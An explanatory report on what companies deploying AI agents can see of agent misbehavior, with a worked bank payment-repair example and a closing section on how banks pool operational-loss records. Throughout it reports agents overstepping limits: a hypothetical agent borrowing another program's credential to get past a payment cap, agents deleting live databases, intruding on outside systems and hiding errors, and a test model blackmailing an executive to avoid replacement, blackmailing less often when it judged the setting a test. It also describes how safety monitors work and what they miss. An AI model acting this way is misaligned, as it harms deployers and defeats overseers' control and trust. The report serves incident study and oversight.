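# Companies that deploy AI agents as a source of evidence about agent misbehavior

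## Who sees what when an AI agent runs inside a company

An AI agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as files, databases, browsers or payment systems. Banks, hospitals and many other companies now give agents real work, and the agents sometimes take or attempt actions that nobody authorized. The company is well placed to notice, but the people who could change the model or write a test for the behavior mostly work elsewhere and may never hear of it.

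A developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains a model and supplies it to others. EU law calls the developer a provider when it puts a system on the market. A deployer, such as a bank or hospital, uses the system in its own work. An evaluator tests models for dangerous abilities or behavior, and may work inside or outside the developer.

A model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, permissions and instructions, carries out the actions it requests, and can record them. A trace is the step-by-step record of a run, including its prompts, tool calls, outputs and permissions. It may also include the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an OpenAI evaluation in which an agent's chain of thought plainly showed its plan to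 cheat by skipping software tests. The paper notes that public collections of AI incidents usually lack this kind of material because it is sensitive and submission is voluntary.

A boundary-crossing is an action that an agent takes or attempts beyond its authority, whether or not harm follows. An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because a control blocked it, a person caught it or the company was lucky. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions and finds that they differ. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU's AI Act define an incident by harm that has actually occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also includes "near harm". The OECD uses "hazard" for an event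 that could plausibly lead to an incident. A blocked attempt may therefore count as an incident under one scheme but not another.

### An invented example: the payment-repair agent

A hypothetical bank runs an agent on its queue of failed payments. Payments fail for routine reasons, such as a wrong digit in an account number, and the agent's job is to read each one, look up the customer's record, correct the error and send the payment again. The bank wrote the harness and rents the model from a developer. The bank instructs the agent to clear as much of the queue as it can and pass the rest to staff. It has also given the agent a credential, in effect a username and password, that lets it change payments of up to €10,000.

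One night the agent reaches a failed payment of €48,000. It finds the wrong digit and submits a correction, which the payment system rejects because the amount is over the limit. The agent then searches a folder where the bank keeps settings for several programs and finds the credential of another program, which reconciles accounts at the end of each day. It resubmits the correction under that credential. The payment system rejects it again because it accepts that credential only from one particular server. The agent marks the payment for staff and goes on to the next. In the morning an employee fixes the digit and releases the payment, which arrives on time, and nobody loses anything.

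The agent crossed a boundary when it used a credential that the bank had not issued for the task. The event was also a near miss, because without the restriction to one server, the agent would have released a sum that the bank requires a human to approve. It was not an incident under any definition that requires harm.

Who could see this depends on where the software runs. The model runs on the developer's machines, or on those of a cloud company that resells it, while the harness runs on the bank's. At each step the harness sends the model the instructions, the history so far and the latest result, and the model returns its next action as text. Nearly everything the agent reads or attempts therefore passes through the developer's servers. The table shows what each party could find if it looked. It assumes that the bank buys the model directly from the developer on standard terms, under which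 the developer temporarily keeps a copy of that text.

| Step | Developer | Cloud or software supplier | Bank (deployer) | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank sets the task and the limit | Instructions and tool descriptions sent to the model | Access settings, if it hosts them | Written policy, limits, who approved them | Public documentation of the model |
| First correction, refused | The attempted call and the error text | The refused call, if it runs the payment software | The same, plus the payment record | Nothing of this run; can test the model on an imitation of the task |
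| Search turns up another credential | The search and its result, as text | File access, if it keeps such logs | The same, plus the credential's owner and purpose | As above |
| Second correction, refused | Another call and another error | A failed attempt under a genuine credential | Security log that it can match to the agent's run | As above |
| Employee releases the payment | Nothing | Ordinary use of its software | Ledger, customer contact, any internal review | Nothing |

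In other arrangements, different companies hold the evidence. If the bank reaches Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed service on Google Cloud, the cloud company processes the data instead of Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and most of the entries in the developer's column no longer apply. If the bank buys a finished payment-repair product, the software supplier runs the harness and holds the trace, and the bank sees only what the product displays. A developer can also host the harness, as Anthropic does with its Claude Managed Agents service, where by default it keeps the session transcripts until the customer deletes them.

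Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor, including the deployer, can see every potential sign of harm. The hypothetical bank knows nothing about the training that made the agent's action likely, and it cannot tell whether the same model does the same thing at forty other banks. Sometimes the developer has the missing information. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from, and four days later OpenAI traced it to its own agents (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

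### What the agent was allowed to do, and what happened next

Unlike the other parties, the deployer usually knows what it authorized the agent to do and finds out what happened in the business afterwards.

A trace alone may not show whether an agent had the authority to act. In the bank's case, it shows a program that is refused, finds another credential and tries it. Plenty of legitimate automation works this way, since companies often issue several credentials to one program and expect it to use whichever fits. The proof that the agent overstepped is in the bank's own register, which shows whose credential it was and what it was for. Authority can also depend on a support ticket, a manager's email or a department's habits, none of which need appear in a prompt.

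OpenAI can flag suspicious behavior by its customers' agents, but it needs the customers to determine whether that behavior was wrong. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes an automated system that checks whether agents are interpreting their instructions properly when they transfer or access sensitive data or make destructive changes. The system reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI warns that a flag does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions, and it tells customers to have the person responsible for the task compare the agent's actions with the intended work.

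What happens after a run is just as hard to see from outside the company. OpenAI's monitor runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor reacts, and stopping the request does not undo the action. OpenAI directs customers to their own task and tool records to find out what happened. In the payment-repair case, the developer has two refusals and a note to staff. It cannot know whether an employee released the payment the next day, whether the customer complained, or whether the correction had meanwhile gone through another way. Some consequences take weeks to surface, and a complaint or a quarterly audit can easily come after the developer has deleted its copy of the run.

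All of this applies only if the deployer keeps its logs and reads them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of cases. They add that some harms are too diffuse for developers or deployers to detect and are discovered only when the people affected complain.

### What developers keep from business customers

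The two developers keep customers' text for roughly a month on standard terms. OpenAI logs the prompts and responses sent through its API, the interface that customers' software uses to call the model, along with the outputs of the classifiers that screen them. It keeps these abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or someone else from harm. Some features store more data. For example, OpenAI's own agent-hosting interface keeps content until the customer deletes it.

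Anthropic's developer documentation says that Anthropic does not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, but *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that Anthropic deletes it within 30 days. The 30-day figure is safer to plan around. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years.

Anthropic requires data from its most capable models to be retained for at least 30 days. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models subject to it, including Claude Fable 5.2, which was added in November. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule exists because some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. By default,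 no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

OpenAI trains on this material only if the customer opts in, and Anthropic only with the customer's express permission. Even on standard terms, the payment-repair agent's trace would probably stay on a server for a month and then be deleted. Nobody at the developer would have had a reason to open it unless a classifier flagged it, and the developer could not have used it to retrain the model without the bank's consent.

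Zero data retention, which is available to customers the developer has approved, removes the stored copy as well. At OpenAI, it keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring logs and turns off the storage of responses. At Anthropic, under what is now called Legacy ZDR, prompts and responses are not stored after the model has answered. Anthropic can still keep flagged content, and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for a particular customer's use of a model when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. Zero retention does not cover certain features, including the agent services that each developer hosts itself, though Anthropic's does cover a version that customers host.

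If the hypothetical bank used zero retention, the developer's column in the table would be almost empty by the next morning. The trace would have passed through the developer's servers, but nobody at the developer could look it up afterward.

Zero retention conflicts with monitoring across many requests, and the conflict became public in 2026. Regulated companies in particular told Anthropic that its 30-day rule was hard to accept. On August 19 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's rule. Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The two designs are similar in that the customer keeps the stored conversations in infrastructure it controls, or holds the encryption keys, and the developer's automated systems analyze them there.

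Banks had a large influence on this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports conversations with every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, and work with a group that includes the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and Wells Fargo. A phased rollout began in the fall, and in the meantime eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero retention for their own internal applications. A real bank with a payment-repair agent might well be among the customers whose traces no employee of the developer can read.

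### What automated monitoring still shows the developer

In the strictest arrangements, the AI developer sees little of what an agent does inside a company. Under zero retention, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. With Private Safety Processing, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert, while the customer receives the full alert and decides whether to share any content. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards sends flags to the customer's own staff and is designed not to require review by Anthropic employees. Anthropic also may not know which person was behind a request, because customers decide whether to pass on identifiers for their users.

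Much of this machinery is also aimed mainly at misuse, meaning people who turn a model to harmful ends. Anthropic says its new system searches for, among other things, attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. Nobody at the invented bank was misusing the model. Both companies do mention agents that go wrong by themselves, and OpenAI gives the example of one that continues after being ordered to stop. But a single blocked attempt in a back office is hard to detect with a system designed to catch hackers.

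OpenAI's misalignment monitor comes closer to the case. It covers the company's Astra models when customers use them through the Responses API with certain settings, but not through the older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists the few fields in the alert for a flagged run: the time, the model, reference numbers for the request and response, whether a block registered, a type, and a short reason. The type can be potentially unintended data transfer, potentially unintended data access, potentially unintended destructive activity, or "other". None of the named types quite fits a borrowed credential. The reason only restates the type, and it is blank for customers with zero retention. The alert would not include the €10,000 limit or the credential's owner. Only the bank can recover those details, by matching the reference number to its own records.

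The alerts are more useful to the deployer. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains how a company can send the alerts from all its projects to one of its own servers. A bank that did this would have a running list of possible boundary violations, each with a pointer into its own logs. It would still have to judge every entry, because the monitor also flags legitimate work, and the list would be incomplete, because the monitor misses some real problems.

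The next step after the bank has judged an entry is less clear. OpenAI invites customers to share content when they want to appeal a decision, clarify legitimate activity or support an investigation of verified abuse. None of these reasons fits well when a bank has seen its agent overstep but there is no abuse and nothing to appeal.

### The question

If the bank's staff notice the attempt and understand it, can their observation lead to a change in the model, a new test or an estimate of how often agents do this? If the information is lost before then, where is it lost, and why?

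Who sees what depends partly on whether anyone is looking. AI safety has not obviously overlooked deployers' evidence, though it is sometimes said to have done so. Sidhu and colleagues found that the major regulations and standards already assign monitoring to the organizations that develop, provide or deploy AI systems. By 2025, Ezell and colleagues had worked out what developers and deployers should retain for investigators, and the largest American banks have spent part of 2026 negotiating over who reviews their agents' logs. Yet Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, which mature high-risk industries do routinely. The payment-repair case is one such near miss. The field may recognize deployers as a source of evidence but not have built anything to collect it.

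## What is known so far about agents exceeding their authority

Many cases of agents exceeding their authority are public, but companies that deploy agents, like the hypothetical bank, have supplied very few. Most come from AI developers who searched their own logs, often months after the event.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps one of the more careful lists of agent misbehavior. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and took 24 from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies taking part in a METR assessment in early 2026 shared the other two anonymously. METR believes that most of the 24 published cases happened during real use, but it knows about them only through the developers. It does not list the developers' customers, such as banks and hospitals,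 among its sources.

These numbers partly reflect how METR searched. It looked through public documents, and it chose its own 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 in which a model had cheated on a test. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. Still, no agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all of them. That is encouraging for a deployer that reads its logs, although an agent that hid the evidence well would be less likely to be on the list.

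### Reports from people who use agents

When deployers report misbehavior publicly, it is usually because an agent has deleted something. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, wrote on X that an agent on the coding platform Replit had deleted his live database after he ordered a freeze on changes. Replit's chief executive responded by announcing that the platform would separate test databases from live ones. In 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, posted that an agent in the coding tool Cursor had deleted the company's live database and its backups. Crane said the agent used a credential it had found in a file unrelated to its task, much as the payment-repair agent did.

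Also in July 2026, several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and entire databases without permission. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a monitor built from news coverage, classifies this as an incident because users lost data.

In all of these cases, the loss was obvious and the people who suffered it were free to talk about it. The hypothetical bank, by contrast, has nothing to restore, because its agent tried the wrong credential and failed. A public post about the attempt would mostly advertise a weakness in the bank's controls.

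Deployers' cases also raise the question of who is at fault. In *A year of AI-agent incidents. The model is rarely the bug*, a blog review of sixteen months of public cases, Arthur argues that the cause is usually mundane, such as permissions that nobody narrowed or a credential that nobody replaced. Deployers can fix these settings themselves, but loose permissions explain why an action succeeded, not why the agent attempted it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using unintended methods when their proper tools were missing or broken. Only the developer can change the training, so developers can also learn from deployers' cases.

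Individual users have produced a much larger collection of cases. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarizes a study of more than 180,000 transcripts that people shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. The researchers found 698 credible cases of scheming or closely related behavior, and a fivefold rise over the six months. The cases grew faster than general discussion of AI misbehavior, so increased attention alone is less likely to explain the rise. It could still reflect growth in the number of people using agents. Employees of a bank or hospital are also unlikely to post their agent's transcripts on X.

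### Outside organizations reached by a developer's agents

An agent can also cross a boundary into an organization that never deployed it. The table gives the dates of four such cases from 2026. In all four, the developer, not a customer, was running the agent.

| Case | Agent acted | Affected organization knew | Developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | By July 16, from its own monitoring | July 20 |
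| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | September 11, from OpenAI's email | By August 12 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July 18 | October 7, from Anthropic | By October 7 |
| Break-in during a cybersecurity test (Anthropic) | January | By September 9, from Anthropic | August |

Only Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed the intrusion by itself. Its monitoring uses language models to pick real threats out of routine security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) described a log of more than 17,000 events produced by an autonomous agent system. The company did not know which model the system used. It first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own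 machines.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI's staff to unexpected activity in one of its cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's technical report, on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face said that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither company had been able to identify the source from its own records, and putting the two sets together took about a day.

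OpenAI had chances to act earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert that responders linked to the message board, but on-call staff decided the test could continue. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal server, and they took it offline. The leaders responsible for incidents still did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and the activity that led to the intrusion began the next day. An independent review by METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had been communicating with one another.

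About eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting and OpenAI understanding what its agents had done. Word of it did not have to leave the company or pass a lawyer's review, yet it still failed to reach the right people. An observation made inside a bank would have to do both to reach the AI developer.

Disclosure took even longer in the Medicare case. An internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved data that was not public. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from emails and texts tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of test and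 training runs. OpenAI took another 29 days to email the agency. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it sat unread for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after the email was sent. The prime minister complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

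OpenAI was responsible for most, but not all, of that delay. The agency had an address for reports about security flaws, but it received this one as an ordinary tip.

The Philadelphia case did much less damage. Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form suggesting that it might have information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the form went to spam and nobody forwarded it to the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to October 7, 81 days after the event. The police then found the form in the site's records, where they had previously had no reason to look.

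### Developers reading their own logs

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the Philadelphia behavior as part of a pattern and groups the cases into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and getting around the limits of a web tool. Anthropic says the impact was minimal. It calls most of the behavior "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The payment-repair agent also fits this description. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make such behavior less likely, a change that a developer can make directly when it finds the problem in its own logs.

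Developers can also search more transcripts than any deployer could, but they still miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in transcripts that the search should have included but didn't. Anthropic found it in August, seven months after it happened, while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, gave 9.2 million of them a closer automated review, and found nothing else as serious. The transcripts came from sources such as tests and training environments, so the result is weak evidence of how Claude behaves for customers.

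A developer may also know about a case and decide not to publish it. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned wiki for German software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly known for weeks. The company said it had not disclosed the episode because it resembled ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported traces of the agents on more outside sites. For example, a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University showed that they had requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times.

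OpenAI then began publishing cases regularly. It released the first six reports under its new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). They covered unreleased models in training and evaluation, whose behavior included hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*). Four more reports followed in October. OpenAI rated two of these incidents critical, but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

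These disclosures are valuable, and few other industries publish this much about their own failures so soon. But they mostly describe models and settings that are unavailable to customers. The Hugging Face tests, for example, were deliberately run without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its products.

### People and automated monitors

People within a company may notice problems that the software misses. The most specific evidence for this is that people reported 38.3% of cloud-service incidents, a figure Sidhu and colleagues take from a 2025 study by Yan and colleagues.

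The figure is only loosely relevant to agents that exceed their authority. Customers complain when a cloud service stops working properly, but a second rejected payment overnight draws no complaints. People could account for a much smaller share of detections when the incidents are near misses, because there is less for them to notice.

OpenAI's experience with its own coding agents suggests that software set up for the purpose can detect misbehavior better than people can. OpenAI both develops and deploys these agents, and it can read everything they write. Its monitor reviewed tens of millions of internal runs and flagged misbehavior within 30 minutes, according to AINews. It identified every case that employees had reported, and others that they had not. Banks could build a similar monitor for their own agents' traces, provided they also gave it their rules on what each agent may do.

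### What banks did, and what bankers say

The July incidents led some banks to restrict what their agents can do. BNN Bloomberg's *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), a Reuters report from November 23, says that several large and mid-sized US banks have tightened controls on their own agents, and that several have set up internal teams to examine their systems. The banks are separating agents from critical systems, giving them fewer credentials, blocking their access to passwords and records, and limiting how long the agents can work. They are also planning how to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. The report relies on unnamed banking and industry sources, and some details come from only one or two of them.

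These measures would have helped the hypothetical bank, whose agent found the other credential in a folder it had no need to open. But trouble at technology companies prompted the measures. Banks learned from disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, which is a good argument for disclosure. If the banks' internal teams found similar behavior in their own agents, they had no equally visible way to share the lesson with technology companies.

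Three top US regulators, among them the Federal Reserve, have been questioning banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether the banks can control increasingly autonomous systems, according to Anand, Seers and Wilkes (2026) in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*.

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks, surveyed 230 banking professionals at community, midsize and large institutions and published the results on June 10, 2026. According to CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* (2026), 72% named kill-switch protocols or regulatory reporting of AI failures as the area where they were least prepared. CIMCON, which sells risk-management products to banks, concludes that nearly three in four banks are not confident they could shut down a malfunctioning model or explain the failure to a regulator.

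The wording does not support that conclusion. The respondents were individuals, and several may have worked at the same bank. A bank's weakest area can still be adequate. The category also combines two different abilities, so the 72% could include people who were sure they could switch a model off but did not know how to report the failure. The survey does suggest that many bankers see stopping AI systems or reporting their failures as a weak point, but it does not show whether any agent had misbehaved.

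Actual cases give some reason to worry about whether agents will be stopped when they cause harm. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where the system was an agent and a stop would have been possible, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical means rather than of legal authority. The sample includes only incidents that ended in harm and became known, so the share doesn't measure how often companies quietly stop an agent in time.

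A survey that asked companies how often their agents had done something unintended would address the question more directly, but companies can count only what they notice, and each would decide for itself what "unintended" means. A bank with good logs could easily report more misbehavior than one that never checks what its agents did.

### Behavior in tests and in real use

A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested, so developers can't learn everything they need to know from tests. This makes deployers' observations much more important, even though tests are cheaper to run, easier to repeat, and don't require negotiating over confidential records.

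Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, placed in a fictional company, could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so recognizing the test may not explain the whole difference. But the gap is large, and in this experiment the runs in which the model recognized the test made it look safer.

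Tests can also overstate misbehavior, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may be bolder than it would be at work. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, the test instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet, and the systems it broke into were real. These cases don't show whether the instructions made Claude bolder, since nobody knows what the same models would have done with accurate information.

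OpenAI's technical report describes an evaluation, built after the Hugging Face incident, of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the cybersecurity tests. OpenAI found that this tendency can drop by more than a factor of 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the model recognizing a test, because the product's instructions and tools also differ. But it does mean that a result from a bare test environment can be a badly wrong prediction of how a model behaves in a product.

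The developer's test results may not hold for a bank that runs the model in its own harness, where the developer has never tested it. A few well-documented observations from real use would show whether the tests resemble the work that customers give to agents. They would not replace the tests, because a bank cannot repeat the same night's work a thousand times with one condition changed, and it should not experiment with real payments.

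### How much anecdotes and surveys can prove

This evidence is arguably just some accidents, disclosures that developers chose to publish, and a survey from a company with something to sell. People post about dramatic deletions but not about agents that stop at a limit. Public accounts also often lack detail, which METR notes makes many of its cases hard to grade and interpret. These sources can't establish whether agents are becoming less trustworthy or which company's model oversteps most. That would require the number of runs as well as the number of failures, a problem covered in the later discussion of rates.

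One well-recorded event is enough to prove that an agent can do a particular thing outside a test, and an evaluator can start building a test from it. The deletions by customers' agents and the intrusion at Hugging Face are recorded well enough for this purpose. They don't establish how common such behavior is, but evaluators don't need to know that before checking whether another model does the same.

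The delays are also solid evidence, because they come from dated records rather than impressions of how agents behave. OpenAI took weeks to recognize what its own staff had seen, and Services Australia did not learn for almost three months that someone had entered its portal. In both cases the developer had the traces, the expertise and a strong reason to investigate. For a near miss at a bank, the developer may have no trace, and the bank may see no reason to tell anyone.

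## How banks pool records of operational losses

For more than twenty years, banks have shared information with one another about failures that cost them money. A bank that loses €48,000 through a botched payment records the loss under international rules. If it belongs to ORX, an association of financial firms, it also sends an anonymized record to a loss data exchange, where firms contribute records of their own operational losses and receive those of others. A loss caused by an AI agent's mistake can already enter this pool like any other, if it is large enough.

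### What a bank writes down

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. The definition comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators whose standards countries write into their own rules. It covers losses from a robbery, a flooded data center or a fine for mis-selling, but not from bad strategy or damage to reputation.

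The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's current rules, *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, require a bank to record when each loss event happened or began, when the bank became aware of it, and when the loss reached its accounts. These dates can be months apart. *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (Laycock 2011), the rulebook that ORX then gave its members, describes a theft on November 10 that the bank noticed on December 15 and booked on January 15.

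The bank also records the gross loss, any money it later recovers, and a description of the causes, with more detail for larger losses. It can leave out losses below €20,000. National supervisors may raise that threshold to €100,000 for the calculation of larger banks' average losses.

The bank then files the loss under one of seven event types: internal fraud; external fraud; employment practices and workplace safety; clients, products and business practices; damage to physical assets; business disruption and system failures; and execution, delivery and process management. The last type includes everyday mistakes, such as a mistyped amount or a missed deadline. An earlier standard, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach*, also divided banks' activities into eight business lines: corporate finance, trading and sales, retail banking, commercial banking, payment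 and settlement, agency services, asset management, and retail brokerage. The current capital formula does not use them, but ORX still sorts losses by a slightly longer list of business lines.

Banks record losses with the same root cause as one event. If a single wrong price in a database spoils hundreds of trades, the bank reports one event. If a clerk makes several mistakes over a period of time, Laycock says the bank should report each one separately. A bank could treat ten bad payments by the same AI agent as ten separate mistakes or as one defect in the model, so the number of events in the loss database would depend on the bank's interpretation.

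### How the record reaches other banks

ORX began in 2002 as a not-for-profit venture of more than a dozen large banks. They incorporated it in Switzerland because of the country's data privacy and confidentiality laws, according to the trade report *New multi-bank op risk data pooling venture*. After five years it had 36 members and had recorded 63,554 loss events totaling €21.8 billion (*ORX report rounds up loss events for members*). ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* draws on data from 79 banks, and the database behind it holds 1,292,110 events with gross losses of €674 billion.

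Members submit data four times a year, and ORX checks it before releasing it to them. Under the 2011 rulebook, each member sent its entire loss history every quarter, so that it could correct old records as well as add new ones. ORX then tested the data. When a record looked wrong, the accounting firm PwC contacted the bank that had submitted it and passed the answer back to ORX. A working group then decided whether the data was good enough to publish. Members also had to have an independent party, such as their auditors, review their data every year.

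Several other rules protected members' identities. A bank reported the country where a loss occurred, but the other members saw only the region. ORX's administrator replaced the bank's internal reference codes with new ones. New members' loss histories entered the pool only in batches from at least four banks, so nobody could tell whose losses had just been added. A bank that left could not withdraw its data, partly because the gap would have shown which records were its own. A very large loss may still reveal which bank reported it.

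A bank that had set money aside for a lawsuit could also wait until the settlement to report the amount, because the other side might otherwise obtain the figure and learn how much the bank expected to pay. These delays make the pool less current, but without the exception, banks' lawyers might well have objected to the whole arrangement.

Banks get access to the pooled data by contributing their own loss data and paying fees. Under the original plan, a bank could see data only for the business categories in which it had submitted its own loss history. Today the global exchange is open only to members. ORX's *From insight to impact* (2026) lists an annual fee of £47,250, plus £59,500 to join. A firm can instead subscribe to ORX Lite for £10,250 a year without contributing losses. That subscription includes the annual loss reports but not the underlying records.

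Restricting access to contributors gives banks a reason to report their losses. Every bank would like to read about the others' failures, but none gains anything directly from describing its own. If anyone who paid could see the records, each bank would do best to subscribe and contribute nothing, and the pool would soon contain few records.

### Why banks joined, and why they stayed

Banks had a financial reason to pool records of their operational losses. Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and part of this requirement covers operational risk. Basel II, the version of the rules that banks were preparing for in 2002, let a bank calculate that part with its own statistical model if its supervisor approved. According to the report on ORX's founding, using such a model could reduce the capital required for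 operational risk by 25% compared with the simpler standardized approach.

The bank's operational risk model had to use external loss data as well as the bank's own. The worst operational losses are rare, and a bank that has never had a rogue trader cannot estimate from its own records how much one would cost. Fred Peemoeller, then head of operational risk at Deutsche Bank, said that even the larger banks still had major problems with the completeness and accuracy of their data. ORX offered banks data on large losses at other banks.

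Basel III, the current version, replaced the internal models with a formula that uses a bank's size and sometimes its own past losses, but never the losses of other banks. Banks under Basel III therefore no longer have the original capital incentive to join ORX.

Banks above a certain size must still collect ten years of losses, and a bank whose records fall short of the standard can face a higher capital requirement. In the EU, this duty applies to banks with a business indicator, a measure of size built mostly from income and expenses, above €750 million. It applies even though their past losses no longer affect the result of the capital formula, according to the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS Operational risk losses mandates* (2025). Once a bank has a clean set of records, sending a copy to ORX adds fairly little work. In return, the bank can compare its losses with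 its peers', decide how much insurance to buy, and test its predictions about rare disasters.

The exchange still has more than twice as many banks as it had after its first five years, so it seems to have outlasted the rule that helped create it. This doesn't show that a similar exchange could start without such a rule, because ORX's founders agreed on definitions and built their reporting systems while the incentive was strong.

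### What it costs to record a loss

Basel III can also penalize a bank for its recorded losses. The capital requirement for operational risk is the business indicator component (BIC), which depends on the bank's size, times the internal loss multiplier (ILM), which depends on its history:

ILM = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. LC, the loss component, is 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years. The BIC is 12% of the first €1 billion of the business indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that.

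A bank with a business indicator of €10 billion has a BIC of €120 million plus 15% of €9 billion, or €1.47 billion. If it has lost an average of €98 million a year, its LC is also €1.47 billion. The ratio is then 1, the multiplier is ln(e) = 1.00, and the bank needs €1.47 billion of capital. If its average losses were twice as high, the ratio would be 2 and the multiplier about 1.24, which would add roughly €350 million to the requirement. A bank with no recorded losses would have a multiplier of about 0.54.

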